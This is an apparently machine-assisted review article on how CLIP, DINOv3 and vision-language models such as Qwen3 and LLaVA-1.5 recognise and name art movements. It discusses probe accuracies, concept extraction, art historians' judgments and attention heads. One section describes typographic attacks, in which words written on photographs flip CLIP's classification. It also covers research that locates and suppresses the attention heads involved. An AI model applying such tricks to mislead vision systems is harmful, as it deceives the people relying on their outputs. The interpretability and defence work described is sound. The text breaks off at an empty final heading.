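We need real paintings with movement labels for evidence about movements. Melis, Bilardello and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification*, compared the final CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv3 on WikiArt. They classified each test painting by style and by genre (the kind of subject, such as landscape or portrait). They did this both by copying the label of the most similar training painting and with a linear probe.

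| Encoder and method | Style accuracy | Genre accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nearest neighbour | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 80.2% |
| CLIP, linear probe | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 65.0% | 83.6% |

For comparison, a convolutional network that Melis and colleagues trained further on the style labels reached 68.6%. DINOv3 comes fairly close without captions or any change to its weights. CLIP is better, and its lead is larger for style than for genre.

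Plain similarity does well on WikiArt, although it failed almost completely on the University of Toronto's stylised photographs. Choosing among 27 styles is easier than finding one painting among hundreds, but content probably matters more. Content hid the style in the photographs, but it can help to identify style in WikiArt, which does not contain the same scene in every style. Impressionists painted many landscapes and Baroque artists many religious scenes, so a neighbour with similar content often belongs to the right movement. A high score on WikiArt may therefore come partly from subject matter.

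Success at identifying a painting's movement may also come from recognising the painter. Using each painting's five nearest neighbours in CLIP, Ashton identified the right artist out of 32 for 47% of the paintings, compared with about 3% by chance. Arshile Gorky is the most extreme case. The method attributed 90% of his paintings to him, but once Ashton removed his other works from the comparison, it placed only 20% in Abstract Expressionism.

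Excluding each painter's other works gives a fairer comparison of encoders trained with and without captions. Under this rule, DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3 that also learned without text, placed 76% of Cubist, 88% of Impressionist and 38% of Surrealist paintings correctly, compared with 80%, 90% and 51% for CLIP. Ashton cautions against comparing absolute scores between encoders, which differ in much more than captions, and puts more weight on the pattern within each one. Surrealism scored lowest in all four encoders, which Ashton attributes to how Surrealist paintings look. The test doesn't control for subject matter, but it uses real movements and unfamiliar painters, so it gives better evidence than the stylised photographs did that an encoder can group works by movement without learning from text.

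Learning from captions is not enough by itself to match CLIP, though it may contribute to CLIP's lead. *VL-KGE* (2026) reports linear probes on two versions of WikiArt, the larger with 217,000 works by 4,200 artists. CLIP did better than both a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs and BLIP, which also learned from captions but with a different training objective.

*StyleDecoupler* (2026) assumes that DINO's output contains mainly content and CLIP's contains both content and style, so it removes the DINO component from the CLIP vector to isolate style. The results for DINOv2 and DINOv3 undermine this assumption, so the subtraction could remove some style as well. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that raw DINOv2 features retrieve content much better than style. But its method greatly improved style retrieval after training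 on those same features, which again suggests that they contain style information that a plain similarity comparison misses.

*Chameleon*, by contrast, presents DINOv3 as the better starting point for style. DINOv3's raw style margin is −0.032, compared with −0.102 for CLIP. However, the DINOv3 figures in this comparison nearly match those of its middle layers on the style test and those of its late layers on the content test, so the comparison apparently used a favourable DINOv3 layer for each test. In layers 18–20, DINOv3's style margin is worse than CLIP's, so the ranking of the two encoders can depend on the layer.

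Findings also conflict on the opposite ability, recognising content despite a change of style. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in CLIP that responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The researchers found no single equivalent in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to captions. Yet in the University of Toronto's *Visual abstraction and neural representations*, DINOv3 retrieved the right category of scene for 97.9% of pictures close to line drawings, compared with 93.5% for SigLIP, which learned from captions, and 25.5% for MAE. DINOv3 and MAE both learned without text, so captions are not necessary for this ability, but the kind of training must matter a great deal.

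None of these tests on real paintings compares how well art movement can be read from different layers of an image encoder. Limpijankit and colleagues read styles layer by layer, but in the language model that receives the encoder's output. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes throughout vision transformers on a range of image-classification tasks. They found that deeper layers do worse mainly when the test pictures differ from those used in pretraining. Paintings may well differ from the photographs that make up much of an encoder's training data, so the final CLS token may be a poor place to look for style.

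Probe accuracy also depends on which part of a block the activations come from. When the training and test pictures differed strongly, Odonnat and colleagues got the best results from activations inside the block's feedforward network, the small network that processes each position separately. When the difference was weak, the normalised output of the attention step was best. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise reports that choosing both the layer and the part of the block improves accuracy much more than choosing the layer alone. Such inner activations usually contain more numbers than the residual stream, which gives a probe more features to use. Even so, the WikiArt scores from final CLS tokens probably understate how well a linear probe could identify movements from other activations in the same encoders, and CLIP's lead over DINOv3 might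 not hold at every depth.

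## How does a vision-language model arrive at the name of an art movement?

Melis and Ashton used labelled paintings to train classifiers on top of image encoders, so the encoders never had to produce the word "Cubism". A vision-language model must generate the name itself, and it can fail even when its image encoder supplies enough information to identify the movement.

*Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner et al., 2024) tested four models on WikiArt's 27 styles without training them for the task. GPT-4o named the right style for 51.6% of the paintings, LLaVA-1.5 for 30.4%, CLIP for 24.6% and OpenFlamingo for 19.8%. A network that other researchers had trained on WikiArt's labels reached 71.2%.

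CLIP's score is surprisingly low given that Melis and colleagues classified about 70% of WikiArt paintings correctly from CLIP's image vectors. They compared paintings with other labelled paintings, whereas Strafforello and colleagues compared each painting with phrases containing style names. The image vectors evidently contain much more information about WikiArt's styles than a comparison with the names reveals. Part of the gap comes from WikiArt's conventions, which a classifier can learn from labelled examples but not from the names alone. On a set of well-known works chosen by art historians, CLIP labelled nearly all Cubist paintings "Analytical Cubism", while GPT-4o called Picasso's Analytical and Synthetic works simply "Cubism".

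Many of the errors are between related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) reports the same pattern in another collection. But CLIP also labelled some Impressionist and Baroque paintings "Contemporary Realism". Strafforello and colleagues suspect CLIP treated the two words as ordinary adjectives describing what the paintings show.

Newer models do better. In the tests by Limpijankit and colleagues, each model chose from only five styles, so guessing would be 20% accurate:

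| Pictures | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Molmo2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern art | 69% | 71% | 51% | 39% |
| Modern art | 74% | 73% | 65% | 29% |
| Architecture | 88% | 84% | 64% | 72% |
| Five very distinct styles | 90% | 93% | 82% | 78% |

The early modern set contains Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. The modern set contains Abstract Expressionism, Color Field, Cubism, Fauvism and Minimalism. GPT-5 and Qwen3 each recognised about three quarters of the Cubist paintings. LLaVA-1.5 recognised 4% of them but 99% of the Abstract Expressionist ones, apparently because it answered "Abstract Expressionism" for most of the modern paintings.

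LLaVA-1.5's trouble with Cubism probably arises after the image encoder, which is a version of CLIP. Ashton classified 80% of Cubist paintings correctly from CLIP's final outputs, even when other works by the same painter were excluded. The comparison is loose, because Ashton used four movements and labelled neighbours, and LLaVA-1.5 receives CLIP's patch vectors instead of its final output. But these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 80% and LLaVA-1.5's 4%.

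A model can also infer a style from facts in the question. When Strafforello and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 who had made a painting and when, its accuracy on JenAesthetics, a collection of about 1,600 oil paintings, rose from 38.8% to 59.3%. The same facts did not help on WikiArt, possibly because many of its painters are less famous. Kanazawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Vision–language Models for Semantic Interpretation of Historical Paintings*, similarly found that catalogue information brought models' interpretations of religious paintings closer to museum descriptions, while the picture itself had little effect.

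High scores on art-history tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize style from an image. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 questions from Italian school exercises and American exams. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 94.6% of the single-answer multiple-choice questions correctly, but correctly filled in only 23.9% of the blanks without a word list. With question format, language and model controlled for, the odds of a correct answer were 24% lower for questions with a picture.

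### How activations become concepts

Limpijankit and colleagues looked for the visual features behind the answers of Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5. They adapted a method developed for objects in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024). Parekh and colleagues collected a captioning model's activations whenever it produced the word "dog", then split them into recurring components, which they call concepts. One concept was most active for black dogs, another for puppies and another for hot dogs.

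Applying this method to whole paintings gave concepts that explained little. One grouped a crowded Northern Renaissance engraving with similar-looking pictures but didn't show which features had led to the model's answer. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore cut every picture into a 4 × 4 grid and gave the model each of the 16 patches as a separate picture, so each set of 2,500 artworks became 40,000 patches. These patches are larger than the ones a vision transformer uses internally.

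For each patch, the prompt listed the five styles and told the model to begin its answer with one of them. The researchers recorded the language model's residual stream at a chosen layer, at the position where the model produced the first token of the style's name. This gave one vector per patch. The vectors form the columns of a matrix Z, which a technique called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates as the product of two smaller matrices:

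Z ≈ UV

Each column of U is the vector u_k of one concept. V has a row for each concept and a column for each patch, and its entries are the concepts' activations, that is, how strongly each concept is present in each patch. The method chooses U and V to minimise

‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0 and ‖u_k‖ ≤ 1 for every concept k

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second adds up the activations, so a larger λ favours describing each patch with only a few concepts. Without the limit on the length of u_k, the method could make the activations arbitrarily small by lengthening the concept vectors.

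Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, and that the method had found a concept for crosshatching, u₁ = (0.6, −0.8, 0), and one for trees, u₂ = (0, 0, 1). An engraving of a forest in which these concepts have activations of 5 and 2 would have the vector

5u₁ + 2u₂ = (3, −4, 2)

Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorisation can't produce the −4 because it requires every number in all three matrices to be zero or more. The semi-nonnegative version applies this rule only to V, so a patch can't contain a negative amount of a concept, which makes the concepts easier to interpret.

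The main analysis used 128 concepts from layer 30 of Qwen3, near the end of the language model. The formula favours a compact reconstruction of the activations, so a concept need not correspond to one visual feature or to anything an art historian would recognise.

### Why the answer is easier to read near the output

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer for a patch from the patch's concept activations. For Qwen3 on the early modern pictures, accuracy was higher in later layers and reached 0.95 at the final layer. They also replaced each activation with one or zero, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. This left only about three concepts active per patch, but the probe still reached an accuracy of 0.85.

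The probe's accuracy should rise towards the output however the model recognises style. The probe predicts the model's answer, correct or not, and the model computes that answer from the final layer's vector at the same position. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to score every possible token, which is close to applying a linear probe. The accuracy of 0.95 therefore mainly shows that 128 concepts preserve the part of the vector that determines the answer. Even eight concepts at layer 30 gave an accuracy of 0.89, which is less surprising given only five possible answers.

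For LLaVA-1.5, concepts from the early layers were enough to predict the answer. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute this to the model giving the same one or two answers nearly every time. A probe could predict such answers fairly well without any information about the picture, so this result does not show that LLaVA-1.5 represents style in its early layers.

Limpijankit and colleagues also measured how closely each concept matched a single style. They took the patches that activate a concept and computed the effective number of styles among them:

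exp(−Σ p(y) log p(y))

Here p(y) is the share of those patches with style y. If half are Baroque and half are Romantic, the effective number is 2. If all five styles are equally common, it is 5. The researchers did this once with WikiArt's labels and once with the model's answers. The averages for Qwen3, with 128 concepts, were:

| Layer | Effective number of styles, WikiArt's labels | Effective number of styles, model's answers |
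|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.47 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3.48 | 2.39 |

Concepts in later layers matched the model's answers more closely, but they matched WikiArt's styles no better at layer 30 than at layer 5. Some late concepts were associated with the answer "Romanticism" although WikiArt files the pictures under Realism. If the later layers were forming a more accurate category of each style, the match with WikiArt should improve too. Using single patches may hide some improvement, since a patch of sky could belong to several styles. Even so, the increase in probe accuracy is better evidence that the model is forming an answer than that it is recognising the style in those layers.

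### Blurring patches and removing concepts

To test whether the concepts contribute to the answer, Limpijankit and colleagues took whole pictures that the model had classified correctly and blurred the four of the 16 patches that the probe linked most strongly to the correct style. For comparison, they blurred four patches chosen at random from the whole picture, and four chosen at random from the other twelve patches. They repeated each random choice ten times and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer:

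Δ = log p(y | blurred picture) − log p(y | original picture)

For example, if blurring lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, Δ is about −0.69. Blurring the targeted patches caused the largest drop for every style, and the difference from random blurring was statistically significant in almost all cases. Blurring random patches that excluded the targeted ones caused the smallest drop. The model answered with a letter from a multiple-choice list, so the effect doesn't depend on the model writing the style's name.

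The test is less informative about what kind of feature matters. In one seascape, the targeted patches contained a ship, blue water and birds, which the probe linked to Romanticism. Blurring them removes brushwork along with the objects, so the loss of texture or of subject matter could explain the drop equally well. The random patches may also have contained less detail, and blurring a ship could affect the answer more than blurring empty sky even if neither had a special connection with Romanticism.

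The researchers also intervened inside the language model. They subtracted a concept's vector u, multiplied by its activation a, from the residual stream h at one layer:

h′ = h − a·u

In the forest example, removing the concept of trees changes (3, −4, 2) to (3, −4, 0). The researchers had the model continue from the altered vector and compared the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. The more strongly the probe linked a concept to a style, the more removing that concept tended to lower the style's probability, with a rank correlation of −0.71.

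This result is good evidence that the language model uses the concepts, at least for single patches that it classifies correctly. It is much weaker evidence that the concepts are visual, because a direction late in the network that only made the word "Baroque" more likely than "Rococo" would pass the same test.

### How art historians judged the concepts

Six art historians on the research team judged whether the 128 concepts made sense. For each concept, three of the historians looked at the 24 patches where it was most active and rated from 1 to 5 how well the patches belonged together. The majority score was at least 3 for 93 concepts (73%), but this is a lenient standard because a 3 meant only that the patches shared some elements. Sixty concepts scored 4 or 5.

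Most of these concepts combined form and content to varying degrees. Few belonged mainly to one style, although one consisted entirely of Rococo patches, mostly details of women. By contrast, the most common theme among the 32 concepts extracted from whole pictures was a style itself. This could mean that the model forms a general category when it processes the whole composition. But the whole-picture vectors come from the position where the model is about to name a style, so they would probably group pictures by style anyway.

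A further study used 50 paintings, ten from each early modern style. For each painting, the historians first named the style, then judged three concepts without knowing which ones the method had associated with the painting and which were chosen at random. Of the 75 associated concepts, they found 13 (17%) absent from the painting, compared with 70% of the random ones. They judged 22 (29%) irrelevant to the style the model had named, compared with 93% of the random ones. They judged 33% of the associated concepts irrelevant to the style they had named themselves.

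The method itself may have caused some of these failures. Qwen3's activations for a small patch differ from its activations for a full painting, so the researchers could not simply look for patch concepts in the full painting's vector. They matched the painting to one whole-picture concept, f, and retrieved the patch concepts, p, that most distinctively accompany it:

PMI(f, p) = log [P(p | f) / P(p)]

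If crosshatching occurs in 20% of all pictures but in 60% of those with a certain whole-picture concept, its score is log 3. Another picture with that concept will probably contain crosshatching, but it may not. Limpijankit and colleagues acknowledge that they occasionally showed the historians concepts that were not in the painting.

The historians also disagreed about the styles. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people beyond what chance would produce, was 0.52. It compares the observed agreement P with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

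κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

If the historians used the five styles about equally often, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) would be 0.2, and two historians would have agreed on about 62% of the paintings. The historians agreed with WikiArt to a similar extent, with an average kappa of 0.55, or about 64% of the paintings under the same assumption. The model matched WikiArt on 70% of the paintings because the researchers had chosen them to reflect its overall accuracy.

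The model thus reproduced WikiArt's labels at least as well as the average historian did. It could have learned the site's labeling conventions from its training data, so this doesn't make it a better judge of style. A historian might also defend some of the answers counted as errors.

### Forests, ships and Doré's prints

The historians noticed that the model relied too heavily on content. It associated a concept for trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than they did. Romantic artists often painted nature, but the historians did not associate forests alone with Romanticism.

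Subject matter is a legitimate clue to style, but a clue such as forests fails when a painter from another movement also paints them. The historians' observation counts against explaining this model's answers by texture alone, and also against the version of the category explanation that treats style as independent of subject matter.

A model that is weak at judging form could rely more on a painting's content. *WP-CLIP* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short in judging paintings on Wölfflin's five contrasts, such as linear versus painterly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than some of the models in *EduArt*, and the result does not show that it relied on content instead.

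Other concepts combined several themes. One consisted mainly of black-and-white Romantic prints, particularly Gustave Doré's illustrations for Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The method associated this concept with Dante Gabriel Rossetti's *The Garland* (1873), which the model correctly classified as Romantic. The historians saw no connection at first because the painting differs from the prints in colour, medium and subject, but the concept made more sense to them alongside the painting's other concepts. The method also associated the concept with Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death*, which the model classified as Baroque but WikiArt labels Northern Renaissance.

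Limpijankit and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses different aspects of one concept for different styles, and write of "compositional neural circuitry". That conclusion is premature because the method inferred the concept's presence from similar pictures, so the concept may not have been active in either painting.

A concept built largely on Doré's prints could also mean that the model recognizes the artist, and it might name Romanticism because a picture looks like a Doré. Recognizing artists was the shortcut that raised image encoders' scores in Ashton's test. The concept's association with Rossetti and Bruegel suggests that it covers more than Doré's own work, though the same doubt remains about whether it was active.

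### Where the picture's information becomes a word

Limpijankit and colleagues took all these readings from the language model, so even layer 5 comes after the whole image encoder. The encoder may have already separated Baroque from Rococo, and the language model only added the names, or the language model may have separated them itself by combining simpler features. Readings from the language model alone can't show which happened.

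Experiments on everyday objects give some idea of how visual information reaches the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studied models including a Qwen3 model and LLaVA-1.5. The researchers asked the same question about two pictures for which the answers differed. While the model processed one picture, they replaced some of its activations at a chosen layer with those from the other picture and measured how much the answer shifted.

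When Qwen3 named an object without a list of options, replacing the activations at the picture's positions changed the answer, but replacing those at the question's positions had no effect at any layer. Information about the object apparently went directly from the picture's positions to the final position, where the model produces its answer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, replacing the question's activations had a substantial effect at several layers, because some of the visual information was now passing through the words of the prompt.

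The prompt that Limpijankit and colleagues used to find their concepts also lists the possible answers. If style behaves like object recognition, information about a Baroque painting may pass through the position of the word "Baroque" before it reaches the answer. The recorded vector would then combine information from the picture and the listed names. Salazar and colleagues did not test style, so this is a conjecture, but it is a good reason not to treat the concepts as purely visual.

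Information probably starts moving from the picture to the answer well before the last layers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) blocked attention between chosen positions in LLaVA-1.5. Preventing the final position from attending to the object's positions hurt performance most noticeably in the middle to late layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead prevented the picture's other positions from attending to the object's positions. In LLaVA models, this had an effect in the early to middle layers and almost none later. Together, these results may mean that information about an object first spreads among the picture's positions and then passes to the answer.

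However, blocking a route can fail to reveal that a model normally uses it. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route in Qwen3, the model still named objects as accurately as before because it switched to getting the information through the text. Their replacement test showed that it normally uses the direct route.

*VScan* (2025) observed LLaVA and Qwen models without blocking anything. The middle layers of the language model attended most to the picture, while the early and late layers attended mainly to text. *VScan* also converted the activations at each layer into a provisional next word, and these predictions had largely stabilised by the middle layers. If the same holds for style, Qwen3's answer is mostly settled by layer 30, and the concepts found there reflect an answer that earlier layers had largely determined.

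Parekh and colleagues applied a similar conversion to concepts. In a language model with 32 layers, they turned each concept's vector into its most likely words and measured how well those words matched the pictures that most activated the concept. In the early layers the match was no better than for random words, and it improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25. Concepts in the earlier layers may still contain visual information in a form this conversion misses, because it uses the matrix that the model applies only after its last layer.

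Converting the style concepts into words gave disappointing labels. For the concept behind the crowded engraving, the words included "strange", "scary" and "mythical", which describe its mood but not its crosshatching. Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare four kinds of automatic label with the art historians' labels. The words read from the concept vectors won 21% of the comparisons, while summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote after looking at the patches won 92%. The summaries had the advantage of being full descriptions, but the gap suggests that the patches grouped by a concept share visual features that its nearest words don't describe.

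## Do image encoders trained on captions learn style as a look or as a word?

A vision-language model answers in words, but CLIP's image encoder outputs only a vector and never receives a caption. During training, the image encoder and the text encoder meet only in a similarity score:

sim(I, t) = ⟨M_image(I), M_text(t)⟩ / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

Here M_image and M_text are the two encoders, I is a picture and t is a caption.

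Captions can shape the image encoder only through its final vector. The error signal starts there and passes back through every layer, so captions affect even the first layer's weights. Their influence should still be strongest in the late layers, because early detectors of edges and colours are useful for almost any visual task, while the last layers have to produce a vector close to the caption's. If two paintings that look quite different both have the caption "a Surrealist painting", training pulls their final vectors towards the same text vector.

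Ashton's results tentatively support this, since CLIP's lead over DINOv2, which was trained without text, was much larger for Surrealism than for Cubism or Impressionism, where different painters' works look more alike.

An encoder could learn a category from captions in this way without responding to the category's name. After training, the image encoder receives the name only if it is written in the picture, for example in the lettering on a poster or a legible signature. Captions often repeat such words, so training rewards the encoder for recognising them.

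### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied early CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, examining single units, or neurons, in the final convolutional layer. One neuron responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

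The encoder's responses to words depend partly on meaning and partly on spelling. Some neurons respond to strings that resemble "-ing", and one responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues also compared the encoder's activations for pictures of single words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". At least for place names, the same late layer contains both general associations and the traces of spelling that the lexical explanation predicts.

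*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a family of art-style neurons that detect different ways of drawing, rendering or photographing a picture. These include medium and technique as well as artistic movement. The paper's detailed case studies cover neurons for people, emotions and regions of the world, so they don't establish whether an art-style neuron also responds to the written name of a style. The survey of families covers only the final convolutional layer, so similar neurons could exist in earlier layers.

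Written words can also override what a picture shows. Goh and colleagues wrote short texts across 1,000 photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels, and measured how often a linear probe switched to their target class. The word "trash" switched the probe to "waste container" for 95.4% of the pictures, "shark" switched it to "great white shark" for 62.2%, and "meow" switched it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. The last result can't come from matching the letters of the class name, so the encoder must have learned to associate the written word with cats.

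### Where written words enter the image vector

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) investigates whether CLIP's image vector keeps written words separate from the things they name. The two are strongly correlated in the vector, but a learned projection can separate them. The projection is applied to the encoder's output, so it does not show which layers or components put the words there.

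Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for those layers. They wrote the name of a wrong class on photographs of 100 kinds of object, so each picture had one label for the object and another for the word. At every layer of several CLIP vision transformers, they trained one linear probe on the CLS token to predict the object and another to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually with depth. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the final layer in every model.

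The sharp rise concerns only the CLS token. The patch vectors may contain the shapes of the letters much earlier, and attention then has to move that information to the CLS token. Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Hufe and colleagues measured how strongly the CLS token attended to the written part of a picture in each head. In the smallest model, the few heads with exceptionally high scores were all in the second half of the network, and the word became readable from the CLS token only after those heads.

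Hufe and colleagues then selected at most 10.1% of each model's heads and removed their contributions to the CLS token. This raised accuracy on the mislabelled photographs by up to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original photographs by less than one point. Reading written words therefore depends on a small part of the encoder that matters little for object recognition.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, separated the two abilities in more detail. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form it takes activations x and computes

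z = σ(W_enc x + b), x̄ = W_dec z

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and each remaining entry measures how strongly one feature is present. Training makes x̄ as close as possible to x. Liu and colleagues gave every attention head its own set of features and trained the system to predict what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream.

Some features responded to a coherent subject, such as Siamese cats. Others responded to pictures that had nothing in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". To tell the two kinds apart, Liu and colleagues took the N pictures that activate a feature and averaged the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors x₁, …, x_N over all pairs:

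clarity = Σ_{i≠j} cos(x_i, x_j) / (N(N − 1))

They treated low clarity as a sign of a word-reading feature. A second score measured how much of a feature's activation came from patches containing writing. Many heads contained mostly one kind of feature, but some had a mix. Turning the word-reading heads' attention away from the patches raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 46.9 points and again lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than about one point.

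The clarity score would be a risky way to find styles. CLIP's vectors strongly reflect subject matter, so a feature that responded equally to Cubist nudes, guitars and landscapes might collect pictures whose vectors are far apart, and score as low as a feature for lettering. The second score would help distinguish the two features, but not perfectly, because Cubists stencilled letters and pasted newspaper into their pictures. A word-reading head may therefore respond to a Cubist collage even if it doesn't contain the word "Cubism".

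Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues designed their tests for art. Most paintings contain little legible writing, so reading probably explains little of CLIP's success with art movements. Reading is more of a concern with posters, prints and signed works.

### Describing attention heads in words

Even where a picture contains no writing, CLIP's shared space lets researchers describe parts of the image encoder in words. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the residual stream. Because it is a running sum, the final image vector is a sum of contributions too:

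M_image(I) = P[Z⁰] + Σ P[attention at layer l] + Σ P[feedforward network at layer l]

All terms refer to the CLS position. Z⁰ is its starting vector, and the matrix P maps the encoder's output into the space that pictures and captions share.

To find out which contributions matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over many photographs. In ViT-L, a CLIP encoder with 24 blocks, replacing the contributions of all the feedforward networks lowered object recognition accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention contributions of all but the last four layers also had little effect, while replacing those of the last four caused a large drop. These tests measure only direct effects, and the early layers still matter because the late heads work on what they compute.

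The concentration in late layers fits the expectation that language has the most influence near the output, but it doesn't prove this, because late layers could also dominate the final vector in an encoder trained without captions.

Gandelsman and colleagues then described each of the 64 heads in the last four layers with an algorithm called TEXTSPAN. It starts with 3,498 short descriptions, most written by ChatGPT, and converts each into a vector with CLIP's text encoder. It chooses the description whose vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output across pictures, removes that vector's direction from the data, and repeats with what remains.

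Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, and three pictures gave (3, 0), (−3, 1) and (0, −1). If "dots" is the direction (1, 0) and "weave" is (0, 1), the variance is 6 along "dots" and 0.67 along "weave", so TEXTSPAN chooses "dots" first. It then removes that direction, which leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and chooses "weave" next.

With 60 descriptions per head and everything outside these heads set to its average, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because each head in ViT-L can vary in only 64 dimensions, and 60 descriptions will cover nearly all of them whatever they mean. The descriptions also preserved more accuracy than random directions at every number the researchers tried, from 10 to 60, which is better evidence.

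Several heads have a recognisable theme. These are the ones closest to style, with layers numbered from 0 to 23:

| Layer | Theme | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Colour | blue palette, purple, pink, orange |
| 22 | Colour | charcoal gray, sepia, high-contrast black and white |
| 22 or 23 | Texture | pointillism, woven basket, barcode, houndstooth, quilted fabric |
| 23 | Medium and genre | surreal digital collage, cinematic portrait, vintage magazine clippings |

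The texture head appears in layer 23 in the main results of Gandelsman and colleagues and in layer 22 in their appendix. These are the last two layers, so a late position doesn't rule out the texture explanation. Although one of the head's descriptions is "pointillism", it probably responds to the look of a fine, repeated pattern rather than to the movement of Seurat and Signac. Its other descriptions include barcodes and houndstooth, which share such a pattern with Seurat's dots but have no other connection with him.

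By contrast, one head in layer 21 has "Surrealist artwork with dreamlike elements" among its top five descriptions, alongside an underwater scene, a winter wonderland and wildlife. This could be a head for dreamlike or unusual settings, which would fit Ashton's view that Surrealists share subject matter more than surface appearance. It could equally be one of the many heads that Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge have no single clear role.

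None of the themes that Gandelsman and colleagues name for individual heads is an art movement. This is weak evidence against a head for Cubism, because TEXTSPAN can only select from the descriptions it starts with and only finds what varies among the images it is given. The output of a head that separates Cubism from Baroque might hardly vary across photographs. Several heads could also represent a movement only in combination.

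The researchers confirmed some of their labels by intervening on the heads. In a standard test, CLIP has to identify the type of bird in photographs that sometimes show water birds on land or land birds on water, and it relies too much on the background. When the researchers replaced the contributions of the heads labelled as location heads with their averages, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave 57.7% at best in five tries. An equivalent test for style would be to remove the texture heads and measure how well CLIP still recognizes each movement.

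*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended this labelling to six CLIP models, using ChatGPT to name the theme shared by each head's descriptions. Heads' roles were less entangled in the larger models. Two versions of ViT-L had entanglement scores of 0.34 and 0.36, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for four smaller models. A texture head in ViT-L may therefore have no equally distinct counterpart in a smaller CLIP.

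### Why text labels can mislead in early layers

TEXTSPAN assumes that a direction has the same meaning inside the encoder as in the final vector. Joseph warns in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* that directions seem to align with the output only from about layer 9 of a 12-layer vision transformer.

Comparing an early layer's activations with text vectors can give them the wrong label. Suppose that in the final vector (1, 0) means "Cubist painting" and (0, 1) means "bright photograph". An early layer might record small geometric planes along (0, 1), which later layers then turn into (1, 0). The comparison would label the early activations "bright photograph", even though they help the encoder recognise Cubism. It could equally label early activations that record brightness "Cubist painting".

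Layer 9 is a rough estimate. Joseph's earlier post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, applied a vision transformer's final classifier to the activations at each layer. For a picture of a cat, the prediction changed from a non-animal to a dog just before the ninth block, then to a cat just before the tenth. That network was trained to name 1,000 kinds of object and was not CLIP. In the comments, Joseph acknowledged that the poor readings from earlier layers might be misleading because the directions there might not be aligned with the classifier's. A linear probe avoids this problem because it learns its own directions at each layer.

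Gandelsman and colleagues labelled only the last four of 24 layers, so the warning hardly affects their results. It does affect any attempt to label every layer with text to find where style turns from a look into a word. The labels would probably make sense only in the late layers, even if the encoder represented the same style throughout.

A sensible text label isn't evidence that a network learned from text. Joseph describes methods that map activations from encoders such as DINOv2 into CLIP's space, where researchers can label them in the same way. The words then come entirely from CLIP. If a DINOv2 head received the label "pointillism", that would be evidence about which pictures the head separates, but not about whether DINOv2 had learned the name.

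Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem of alignment because they find features without using text, and researchers can train them at any layer of CLIP or DINO. The CLIP feature for accidents responds to both photographs and cartoons, which shows that a feature can stay active when the medium changes. A feature for an art movement would have to stay active across different subjects. Joseph cautions that a feature with a clear theme may have no effect on the output, and gives the example of a feature for pies in layer 9 of a small CLIP model.

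### When the words for style do not match the pictures

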